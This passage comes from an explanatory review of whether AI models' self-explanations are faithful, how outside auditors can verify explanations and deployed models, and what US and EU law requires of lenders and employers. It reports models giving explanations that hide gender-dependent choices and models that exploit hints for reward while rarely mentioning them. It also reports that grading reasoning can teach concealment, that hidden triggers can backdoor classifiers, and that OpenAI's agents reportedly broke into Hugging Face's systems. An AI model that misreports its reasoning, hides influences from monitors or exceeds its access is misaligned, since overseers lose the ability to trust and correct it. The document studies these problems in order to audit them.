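If $A_0$ is the reader's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ is the accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

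Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%. The largest possible improvement was 20 points, so the gain is 6/20, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, with five other language models as readers. Every model's explanations made the readers more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, but corrected only 11.0% to 36.5% of their mistakes. These results are still much better than those from 2023, when Chen, Zhong and colleagues found no correlation between how convincing self-explanations were and how well they helped people predict a model.

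Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five readers. In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Under its stated principle, it should have continued straight again, and an auditor would have found this inconsistency only by trying the second case.

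Mayne and colleagues think most failures happen because models have trouble describing how they used the most relevant features, not because they are hiding a bias, as the model in that example appears to be. When the researchers asked models to predict people's incomes, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead if the second person had a different level of education. Changing sex, race or age made no difference. These results don't rule out a hidden bias in an individual hiring decision, because they are averages and because a model that rarely used sex to predict income would give few misleading explanations about it.

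### Training with measured effects instead of human approval

A computer can measure what happens when a model's input changes, so developers can train models to give explanations that match those measurements. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B, an open model, on multiple-choice questions with and without a short hint such as "Hint: A". They trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

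They also tried a harder question about the model's internals, similar to the swaps that Geiger and colleagues used. The model had to predict how its answer would change if they replaced some of its activations with those from a different sentence. For each task, they trained Llama-3.1-8B, another model, on the same data about Qwen:

| Model making the predictions about Qwen3-8B | Fully correct, removing a hint | Fully correct, replacing activations |
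|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 83.4% | 64.0% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer changed in about half of them. Training clearly helped, but the researchers trained a separate copy for each kind of question, so the results don't show that learning to answer one kind improves answers to another. The copies describe the original model, so if the company deployed a trained copy to screen résumés, it would have to check that the explanations were still true of the copy.

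*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of behaviour. One AI model looks for unexpected responses from another and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B got the range of a computer function wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which misleadingly suggested a range. After the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2.

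The researchers then trained two models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. They labelled an example "yes" if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed by at most 15. Both models improved on new investigations, and also on prompts from a new source and on hint tests, neither of which was used in training. This is stronger evidence of transfer than earlier work provides. Karvonen and colleagues report that a method in a 2026 study by Hase and Potts gained 35 points on hint tests but only 2 on more general questions.

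Training models to write explanations worked less well. In hint tests, the larger model's accuracy at attributing its answers to the hint rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but the smaller model's did not improve. On other behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the models confidently described specific effects that were often wrong. Training a model on measured effects therefore doesn't guarantee that its written explanations are reliable.

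The researchers ran the trained models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so these results may not apply to models that reason at length. They also removed cases where the behaviour changed for no clear reason after small edits. A hiring chatbot may have many such cases, and its explanations of them could be much worse.

### Does the model know something outsiders don't?

Supporters of self-explanation believe a model can use information about its own computation that an outside observer can't get. Researchers call this privileged access. If models have such access, asking one could reveal a reason for its output that nobody thought to test.

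Mayne and colleagues' results support this idea. Models' own explanations helped readers more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But a model could produce this result without observing its own reasoning. Suppose a chatbot consistently favours experience over qualifications, both in its decisions and in its opinions about hiring. Its explanation would then help readers predict its decisions better than an outsider's would, even if the chatbot had no access to the computation behind them.

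Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training the outsider on data about the target model, and Qwen still explained itself better than Llama explained it. But in another experiment, Llama-3-8B described the internal features of its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, about as well as the successor did (77.0 against 76.2). They also found that explainers did better when their activations resembled the target's. The advantage may therefore come from having a network similar to the target's, which an outside auditor's model could also have.

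Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on data about themselves and about each other, and found that each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a further negative result, from Song and colleagues, who found that models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) than at predicting other models'.

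The evidence for privileged access is therefore mixed, and it comes from tasks quite unlike a contested rejection. But tools that read a model's activations from outside aren't yet a clear alternative. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three such tools, including sparse autoencoders, and none improved its predictions of how edits would affect behaviour. The tools often identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

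A lawyer doesn't have to settle this argument to use a self-explanation. The chatbot's answer may suggest something worth testing, and the test result counts as evidence even if the chatbot was only guessing. Li and colleagues likewise say that people must check self-explanations with more rigorous methods in high-stakes settings. This is harder when nobody can run a clean test, for example to find out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being evaluated. The explanation may then be all an auditor has, and good results on testable cases justify only limited trust in it.

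### Keeping the reasoning readable

A chain of thought can be useful to an auditor even if it isn't completely faithful. An auditor can catch a model that penalises women if its reasoning usually mentions gender when gender affects the decision. Young reports that Baker and colleagues defended this weaker standard in 2025. Researchers call how well someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning "monitorability".

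Monitorability can change as training continues. Young reports that in Chen, Benton and colleagues' experiments, rewarding models for correct answers made their reasoning modestly more faithful at first, but the gains then levelled off. When models instead learned during training to exploit hints to earn rewards, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Grading the reasoning itself can also teach a model to hide what influenced its answer. If an automated grader penalises any chain of thought that mentions an applicant's gender, a model can avoid the penalty by ignoring gender or by using it without mentioning it. The second may well be easier to learn, and the grader can't distinguish between them. Baker and colleagues warn of "the risks of promoting obfuscation" in the title of their paper. A company that wants to use the reasoning as audit evidence therefore has good reason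 to grade only the final answers and keep the reasoning hidden from the grader, but it then loses a direct way to correct bad reasoning.

Some researchers train the chain of thought, rewarding a model for acknowledging a hint only when removing the hint changes the answer. This is safer than rewarding reasoning that looks good, because an experiment determines whether the model should acknowledge the hint. But a model could learn to report planted hints without becoming more likely to disclose anything else that affects its answers, which would fit the small general gain in Hase and Potts's study.

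Researchers have also shown that models can hide information in reasoning that looks ordinary, so reading the reasoning can't be the only safeguard. The company should run the hint test before and after each stage of training, with the same hints and judge. Young's results show that changing either can move the rate a lot, which would make a drop hard to interpret.

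## Auditing explanations from outside the company

A company that tests explanations of its hiring model usually wants to know whether they are true. But if a rejected applicant sues, the company may prefer an explanation she can't dispute. It controls both the model and the software that explains it, and researchers have shown that developers can make models produce explanations that hide what the models rely on. An outside auditor, such as a regulator or the applicant's lawyer, therefore can't trust the explanation, the company's tests of it, or even the company's word about which model it uses.

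### What each kind of access allows

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each output. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, and lets the auditor fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers material about the model, such as its training data, code and internal test results.

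For an audit of explanations, it also matters whether the auditor receives the company's explanations and may submit masked inputs:

| The auditor has | What the auditor can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether a realistic edit, such as replacing "Woman" with "Man", changes the decision | Whether the company's explanations are true |
| Outputs and explanations | Whether each explanation fits the decisions on similar résumés | Whether the listed words affected this decision |
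| The right to submit masked inputs | Erasure tests, with random masking for comparison | Whether the model's activations on masked résumés look normal |
| Weights and training records | The activations, and how the company masked its training résumés | Whether applicants face this model or another one |

Casper and colleagues argue that explanation methods that only change inputs and watch outputs are often misleading, and that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum every auditor should get, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and is less risky than deeper access. The objection that these methods mislead is weaker for a model with masked fine-tuning, since the auditor can test "the model needed this word" directly, but it still applies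 fully to claims about concepts inside the model. The objection about finite queries applies to any claim that nothing else mattered.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much auditors benefit from deeper access to a model. They trained small networks as auditors and varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make and its access to the audited model's internals. More queries and a larger auditing network improved estimates of a fairness gap between two groups much more than access to internals did.

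The results were different when the auditor had to spot false answers, in which the company reported the model's response to another input. The auditing networks did no better than chance when they saw only the model's decisions, however many queries they made. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. The audited models were tiny classifiers with five input features, so the gains may not be the same size for a language model.

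Deeper access can also give an auditor false confidence. In a third task, the networks learned to detect lies told by four large language models. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged 0.67 on other kinds.

Companies often grant much less than this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

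Companies resist giving auditors deeper access partly because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers, or having them work on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 300 inspectors who work on site at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors could address the remaining risk.

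### Comparing an explanation with other people's decisions

Suppose the lawyer can't query the model, but a campaign group has collected résumés, decisions and explanations from many applicants. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how much an auditor can learn from such a collection. Their auditor receives a random sample and can't choose the inputs.

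They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within some region around the applicant. For example, the company might claim that the model rejects everyone with less than three years' experience and a gap of over a year. If the model accepts some of those people, the rule is partly wrong. The auditor wants to estimate how often the company's rules are wrong by more than a tolerance $\gamma$:

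$$L_\gamma=\Pr_{x}\left[\,\Pr_{x'}\left(g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\right)\geq\gamma\,\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $R_x$ is the region around applicant $x$, $g_x$ is the rule for that region, and $x'$ is another applicant in it.

To test a rule, the auditor needs other applicants in the rule's region. If the region covers one applicant in ten, a collection of 1,000 applicants should contain about 100 of them. If it covers one in 10,000, the same collection has only about a 10% chance of containing even one, and the auditor would need about a million records to find 100.

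Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor can't avoid this problem by combining weak evidence from many regions. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population covered by the smallest region. Unless the number of records exceeds roughly $1/\lambda$, any auditing method will be wrong at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of records proportional to $1/\lambda$, so small regions are the main obstacle.

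Regions can become extremely small when inputs have many features. In one artificial example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule either errs on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than a billionth of the data.

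The lower bound describes the worst case, and real applicants don't lie on nested spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that rules for tabular data with few features can cover enough people to be auditable. They argue, but don't measure, that explanations of images usually can't. Their framework also excludes SHAP because it doesn't define a region.

A rule that passes the audit could still be misleading. If nearly everyone in the region with a long career gap is a woman, a rule based on long gaps could match every decision of a model that uses gender. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call passing their audit necessary but not sufficient for trust. They conclude that auditors need more access to the model, but leave open what kind.

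Claims about words are much easier to test if the auditor has the right to submit masked résumés. Decisions about other applicants can't show what the model would do with this applicant's résumé with 20 words hidden, because nobody else will have submitted that version. The auditor can create as many masked versions as the test needs, however rare the original résumé is.

### Using the company's explanations to save queries

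Explanations can also help an auditor who chooses the inputs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a model ever uses a particular feature, such as gender. The auditor can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in gender and look for a pair with different decisions. It examines how many queries the auditor saves if the company also returns a truthful explanation with each decision.

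An auditor can check with a single query whether a model that adds up weighted features uses gender, if the explanation is the closest input that would get the opposite decision. That input differs from the original in every feature that has any weight and in no others, so if gender differs between the two, the model uses it.

A decision tree checks a series of conditions on the input, and the explanation is the list of conditions that led to the decision. In the worst case, the auditor has to explore the whole tree. On a set of census records, though, Yadav and colleagues needed only 9 to 11 queries on average to find that trees with hundreds of branching points used gender, compared with 160 to 299 for random testing.

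Explanations no longer reduce the number of queries an auditor needs if the company may be lying. Suppose the company explains a decision with a rule and claims that the rule holds for 98% of the cases it covers. Checking that figure to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 queries by Yadav and colleagues' formula. If 1% of all possible pairs of inputs that differ only in gender would reveal its use, random testing needs about 300 pairs to find one with the same confidence. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who suspects dishonesty to ignore the explanations and test the decisions. If the company gives the auditor decisions and explanations from a model other than the one it actually uses, no number of queries will expose it. They suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the auditor.

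Even an untrusted explanation may help an auditor detect tampering. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) tested text classifiers that return written reasons and had been tampered with so that hidden triggers changed their answers. A single query often revealed the tampering, because the answer changed and the reason no longer fitted the text. Detection worked less well when the tampering also disguised the explanations. The paper calls explanations "useful traces, not certificates" and leaves open whether a reason actually caused the decision.

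### How many explanations to test

An auditor can rarely test every explanation, and a random sample supports only a limited conclusion. If a share $p$ of all the company's explanations would fail the test, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen ones all pass is $(1-p)^n$. With a failure rate of 1% and a sample of 300, that chance is about 4.9%, so if all 300 pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

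Finding rarer failures takes proportionally more work. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor needs

$$n\approx\frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{1}{0.05}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

At a true failure rate of 0.1%, that means about 3,000 explanations. A company that rejects 100,000 people a year would still give 100 of them a false explanation at that rate.

The overall rate of false explanations can be low even when every explanation given to one group is false. Suppose 0.5% of applicants mention a women's organisation, and the company misleads all of them. The overall rate is still below 1%, and a random sample of 300 applicants has a 22% chance of including no one from this group. An auditor who suspects discrimination against a group should therefore draw a separate sample from it.

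Random sampling also can't find failures that the test misses. For example, masking one word at a time will miss words that duplicate each other, such as "Woman" and "sorority", however large the sample is. The result applies only to the model in use at the time and the list of decisions the auditor sampled from. If the company prepared that list, the auditor should check it against rejection letters collected from applicants.

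### Keeping the company from recognising the test

The arithmetic also assumes that the company treats the auditor's cases like any others. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams, although Meta had not filtered them systematically.

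In a fairness test with 400 queries split evenly between two groups, a company that recognises the test can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing only two answers. The auditor can mix in $k$ check items whose true answers are already known. If the company changes $m$ of its $n$ answers, the chance of catching it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

where $q$ is the probability that the company can't tell a check item from the rest. With 20 undetectable check items, the auditor would catch two changed answers out of 400 less than 10% of the time, but 40 changed answers 88% of the time.

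Godinot and colleagues therefore try to force a dishonest company to change more answers. The company has to answer a much larger set of queries, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor retrieve only the answers it wants without revealing which ones. To be reasonably sure of altering the audit's result, the company must falsify answers throughout the larger set.

That analysis covers fairness tests of decisions, but hiding 300 explanations among 10,000 should help for the same reason. Hiding helps less with an erasure test, because a mask token reveals that somebody is testing the model. The auditor can still hide one masked résumé among other masked résumés, but not among ordinary applications.

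### Checking that it is the deployed model

Even honest answers are useless to an auditor if they come from the wrong model. Customers who buy access to a language model face a similar risk, because a reseller could save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. *KBF* (2026) compares a suspect service with the developer's official one by testing both with questions at the edge of the model's knowledge. The method caught all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself.

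*API-TAIL* (2026) describes harder conditions, in which the provider swaps only a small share of its answers. An honest provider may also run the right model with different settings from the auditor's, and a crude test would wrongly flag this as a swap.

Both approaches require a trusted copy for comparison. A hiring company's private model has no official version elsewhere, so the auditor would need its weights. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), no software method reliably catches a provider determined to cheat. The paper's preferred solution is secure hardware, which can certify what software and weights it is running.

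Cryptography offers another option. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combine two tools. A commitment is a short string, computed from the weights, that reveals nothing about them but that the company can't later match to different weights. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a computation was correct without showing them the private data behind it. Applied to LIME, the procedure is as follows:

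1. Before it receives any queries, the company publishes a commitment to its model's weights. It also commits to a secret random number, and either commits to or publishes the settings for LIME.
2. The applicant submits her data with a random number of her own.
3. The company combines the two random numbers and uses the result to generate the altered copies of her data that LIME needs. Neither side can therefore choose convenient copies.
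4. The company runs the model on the copies, fits the explanation, and returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that it did all this with the committed weights.
5. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitment.

Yadav and colleagues tested several versions of standard LIME, and BorderLIME, which first looks for a nearby input with the opposite decision and explains the model there. For small neural networks and 300 altered copies, a typical version of each gave these results on a server with 64 processors:

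| | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The slowest version of standard LIME took about a minute and a half. This is practical for an applicant, who only has to check the proof. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units and at most 23 input features, so they had fewer than 1,000 parameters, compared with 125 million in the smaller RoBERTa.

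*FairZK* (2025) takes 343 seconds to prove that a model with 47 million parameters is fair. It calculates fairness from the weights and summary information about the inputs, which avoids proving individual runs of the model. An explanation of one decision can't be proved this way, but a proof of the lawyer's own test would cover only two runs, one with "Woman" and one with the word masked, instead of 300.

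### Why a valid proof can accompany a false explanation

*ExpProof* guarantees that the company ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME's explanation is faithful. LIME's explanations of Jain and colleagues' image network depended heavily on the fill colour, and a company could produce a valid proof for any of them. Yadav and colleagues say that their system also doesn't protect against a model built to mislead, and they present it as only one of the requirements for a trustworthy explanation.

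The company should also commit to its model before it learns anything about the test résumés, and the auditor should use new résumés for every audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) examined nine published schemes for proving that a hidden model is accurate, fair or private. Six were at least partly vulnerable to a company that knew the test in advance. In one demonstration, a model with a valid proof scored over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on new data of the same kind.

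Some proofs come closer to checking faithfulness. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) describes a protocol for checking claims about how a model would have behaved if the developer had trained it on different data. An auditor with limited computing power can check how well the claims predict the model's behavior, however the developer tries to cheat. The auditor has to retrain the model several times, but the number of retrainings doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. The protocol covers the effects of training examples and parts of a model, so it wouldn't directly settle a dispute about a word in a résumé.

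### Can an auditor use a hook that the company built?

Masked fine-tuning makes an erasure test fair if the company does it honestly. But a company could falsely claim to have fine-tuned its model this way, or could supply a model that behaves well only when its input is masked.

The hook is still useful when results are unfavourable. A company can dismiss an ordinary model's response to a mask as arbitrary, but less easily once it has advertised support for masked inputs. Favourable results are weaker evidence. If masking "Woman" changes nothing, the model may be ignoring the word, or the company may have arranged for the test to come out that way.

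Before relying on a favourable result, the auditor should repeat the company's checks and add some more:

- Confirm that the company committed to the model before it saw the test résumés, and that applicants' decisions come from the same model.
- Mask whole résumés and compare the model's accuracy with the class-majority baseline, using outcomes that the auditor has verified.
- Run MaSF on the weights, with the auditor's own validation résumés and the exact masks under test. The company could falsify activations that it merely reports.
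- Mask random words as well as the words in the explanation, to see whether the model reacts to any mask at all.
- Read the training records to find out whether the company masked words at random, at every rate from 0 to 100%, and in every part of the input that the audit will mask.
- Replace the disputed words with ordinary alternatives and submit the résumés as normal applications.
- Repeat all of this whenever the company updates the model.

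Without the weights or training records, the auditor can't run MaSF or verify how the company trained the hook, but can still test replacements. This is the hardest check for the company to manipulate because an edited résumé looks like any other application. If replacing "Woman" changes the decision but masking it does not, the hook may be faulty, or the model may have inferred the missing word from the rest of the line. Masking the whole line would help to show which. Either way, the company can't use the masking result to claim that "Woman" made no difference.

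## Using audited explanations to hold decision-makers to account

An audit may establish that the word "Woman" raised an applicant's rejection score, but this doesn't oblige the company to do anything. To hold the company to account, the applicant needs a right to its reasons, somebody with enough access to check them, and a penalty if they are false. Faithfulness tests help with the checking, but the right and the penalty have to come from a law or a contract.

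American lenders have been legally required to explain credit denials for half a century. If a bank uses a model to refuse someone a credit card, it has to tell them the principal reasons, and failing to do so is unlawful even if the refusal was justified. Credit denials therefore show what happens when the law requires explanations of decisions made with black-box models.

### What an American lender has to disclose

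The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which a federal rule called Regulation B implements. As Shanklin and colleagues recount, Congress added the duty in 1976 because it expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. The notice is also meant to teach applicants the reasons for a decision, so they can correct errors in their files or improve their chances next time.

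The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation of Regulation B. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision, and sets these conditions for the reasons:

- They must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to creditworthiness, such as the age of the applicant's car.
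- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

The lender also can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the regulation quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

This amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness, but it doesn't include a test for it. The CFPB accepts various methods for choosing the reasons and describes two. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of applicants who only just passed or of all applicants. Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, as on a traditional scorecard that adds up points. A neural network combines the factors, so the lender has to find another way to divide the result among them.

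For a few years, the CFPB gave lenders more guidance on complex models. In a 2022 circular, it said lenders owed accurate reasons even if they didn't understand their own algorithms. In a second circular in 2023, it explained how specific the reasons should be (CFPB, 2024). If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, citing "insufficient projected income" would probably not satisfy the law. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

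The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) notes that the bureau did not question their content. The circulars never imposed legal duties of their own, so lenders must still give applicants accurate reasons. But applicants can no longer cite a current official statement that complexity is no excuse.

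In April 2026, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency changed Regulation B to remove the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that harmed a protected group. The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Shanklin and colleagues report that the rule kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

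### Dividing a denial among its causes

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to find the principal reasons for a neural network's decision, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start from a model that predicts the probability of default, $p$. They work with its log-odds, $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which rise as default becomes more likely. The procedure is as follows:

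1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Calculate the difference in log-odds between the declined applicant and the reference.
3. Divide the difference among the factors using Shapley values, switching each factor from the reference's value to the applicant's instead of unmasking it.
4. Give the factors with the largest contributions as the reasons.

The method's name is Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap. With only two factors, the contribution of the first is

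$$E_1=\tfrac12\left[f(x_1^D,x_2^D)-f(x_1^A,x_2^D)\right]+\tfrac12\left[f(x_1^D,x_2^A)-f(x_1^A,x_2^A)\right]$$

where $D$ marks the declined applicant's values and $A$ the reference's. The first bracket is the effect of the first factor when the second has the declined applicant's value, and the second bracket is its effect when the second has the reference's value. With $K$ factors, the calculation takes $2^K$ runs of the model, which is 1,024 for ten factors and about a million for 20.

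Nair and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with a model that declined anyone whose probability of default was above 25%. One declined applicant had a 29.4% probability of default, compared with 1.6% for the reference. Her short credit history accounted for 59.5% of the difference in log-odds, and her credit inquiries in the past year for 31.2%.

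Switching factors separately can create people who could not exist. In the demonstration, one factor counted accounts that had fallen behind in the past 12 months, and another counted those that had fallen behind in the past six. A declined applicant had four in the past 12 months and two in the past six, so some steps of the calculation describe someone with two late accounts in the past six months and none in the past year. Such inputs are again out of distribution, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be unreliable on them.

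Their solution is to group closely related factors and switch them together, which can also change the reasons given in the notice. This second applicant's two largest separate contributions were the number of late accounts and the amount past due, so a notice with two reasons would have described the same problem twice. After grouping, the reasons would be late payments and a short credit history.

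The groups can make a notice less informative, though. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large contribution from a group about revolving credit doesn't reveal whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. The applicant would need to know which to fix.

Nair and colleagues also constrained the network so that its explanations would make sense. For example, more late payments could only raise the predicted risk. Without a constraint like this, an applicant might receive a faithful notice that she had been late too *rarely*. The constraint did not reduce performance in the demonstration. The constrained network scored 0.797 at ranking defaulters above other customers, compared with 0.787 for an unconstrained one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

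### How the lender's choices change the reasons

B-Shap always accounts for the whole difference between an applicant and a reference applicant, but the lender chooses the reference. In the demonstration, the reference was at the 75th percentile on every factor, with credit age reversed so that higher values meant a shorter history. The approval threshold of 25% corresponds to log-odds of −1.10. The first declined applicant was at −0.88, so she missed approval by 0.22. The reference was at −4.12, which is 3.24 away from her score. More than 90% of that gap is the difference between barely qualifying and qualifying as easily as the reference did.

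A rejected loan applicant wants to know why she fell short of approval, not why she fell short of an excellent borrower. Shanklin and colleagues therefore argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, and note that the first of the CFPB's two methods also compares her with people who barely passed. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, and they mention using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. But they warn that a reference that changes from person to person may be hard to explain to customers.

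Even with a suitable reference, the lender has to decide how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short credit history and high utilization (heavy use of available credit) raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency raises the log-odds by 3 and recent inquiries by 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

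| Factor | B-Shap contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

The formula above gives each of the interacting factors $\tfrac12(4)+\tfrac12(0)=2$, so a notice limited to two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would help the applicant more. If she needed to lower her log-odds by 3.5 to qualify, correcting her utilization would be enough, but correcting her delinquency would not. If the utilization figure was a mistake, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

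Selecting the reasons by comprehensiveness would also produce a different notice, because replacing delinquency and utilization together lowers the log-odds by 7, while replacing delinquency and inquiries lowers them by 5.5.

Shanklin and colleagues show that ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in the opposite case, where the model adds a penalty if *either* of two factors is bad. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the lender's notice, much as masking "Woman" did nothing while "sorority" remained. They conclude that B-Shap's fair division of a joint effect doesn't by itself justify using it to choose principal reasons. The lender has to explain why that division serves the purposes of the notice.

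A sensible precaution is to calculate both rankings and investigate any case where they disagree. In this example, the lender could name all four factors and stay within the CFPB's suggested limit. With 20 factors, it would have to decide which kind of importance matters more, and Regulation B does not specify which.

### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

European law gives people a broader right but defines it less precisely. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found no general right to an explanation in the GDPR and expected that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle what the regulation required.

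The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the right to an explanation in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company that ran the check claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

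The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a statement is easy to audit. If a company says that an extra €200 of monthly income would have led to approval, an auditor can change the income and rerun the model, without any masking.

Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring. They can ask for one if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must describe the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. The company that uses the system must provide the explanation, even if it bought the system from someone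 else. An employer would therefore want its supplier to include any diagnostic hooks, and the records of how it trained them, in the purchase.

It is less clear when people can start to use this right. An amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products, which Article 86 does not cover.

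Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement, separate from the main duties for high-risk systems, so the delay does not obviously suspend it. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A company could therefore argue that the right has no effect until December 2027, though an applicant could reply that the Act already lists hiring among the high-risk uses. If the decision was fully automated, she would be safer relying on the GDPR until a court or regulator settles the question.

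None of these rules requires a faithfulness test. Regulation B requires accurate reasons, and the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, but neither specifies how to measure accuracy or how much error is acceptable. Article 86 calls for "clear and meaningful" explanations, but a plausible, false explanation could appear to meet that standard.

### Can a company be trusted to explain itself?

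Bordt and colleagues doubt that post-hoc explanations can serve these laws at all. When engineers debug their own model, everybody involved wants an accurate explanation. When a bank explains a refusal to someone who may sue, it wants an explanation that she can't contest. The bank doesn't need to lie to get one, because it has so much freedom in how it produces the explanation:

- It can choose the method. Four popular methods gave clearly different accounts of the same prediction by the same model.
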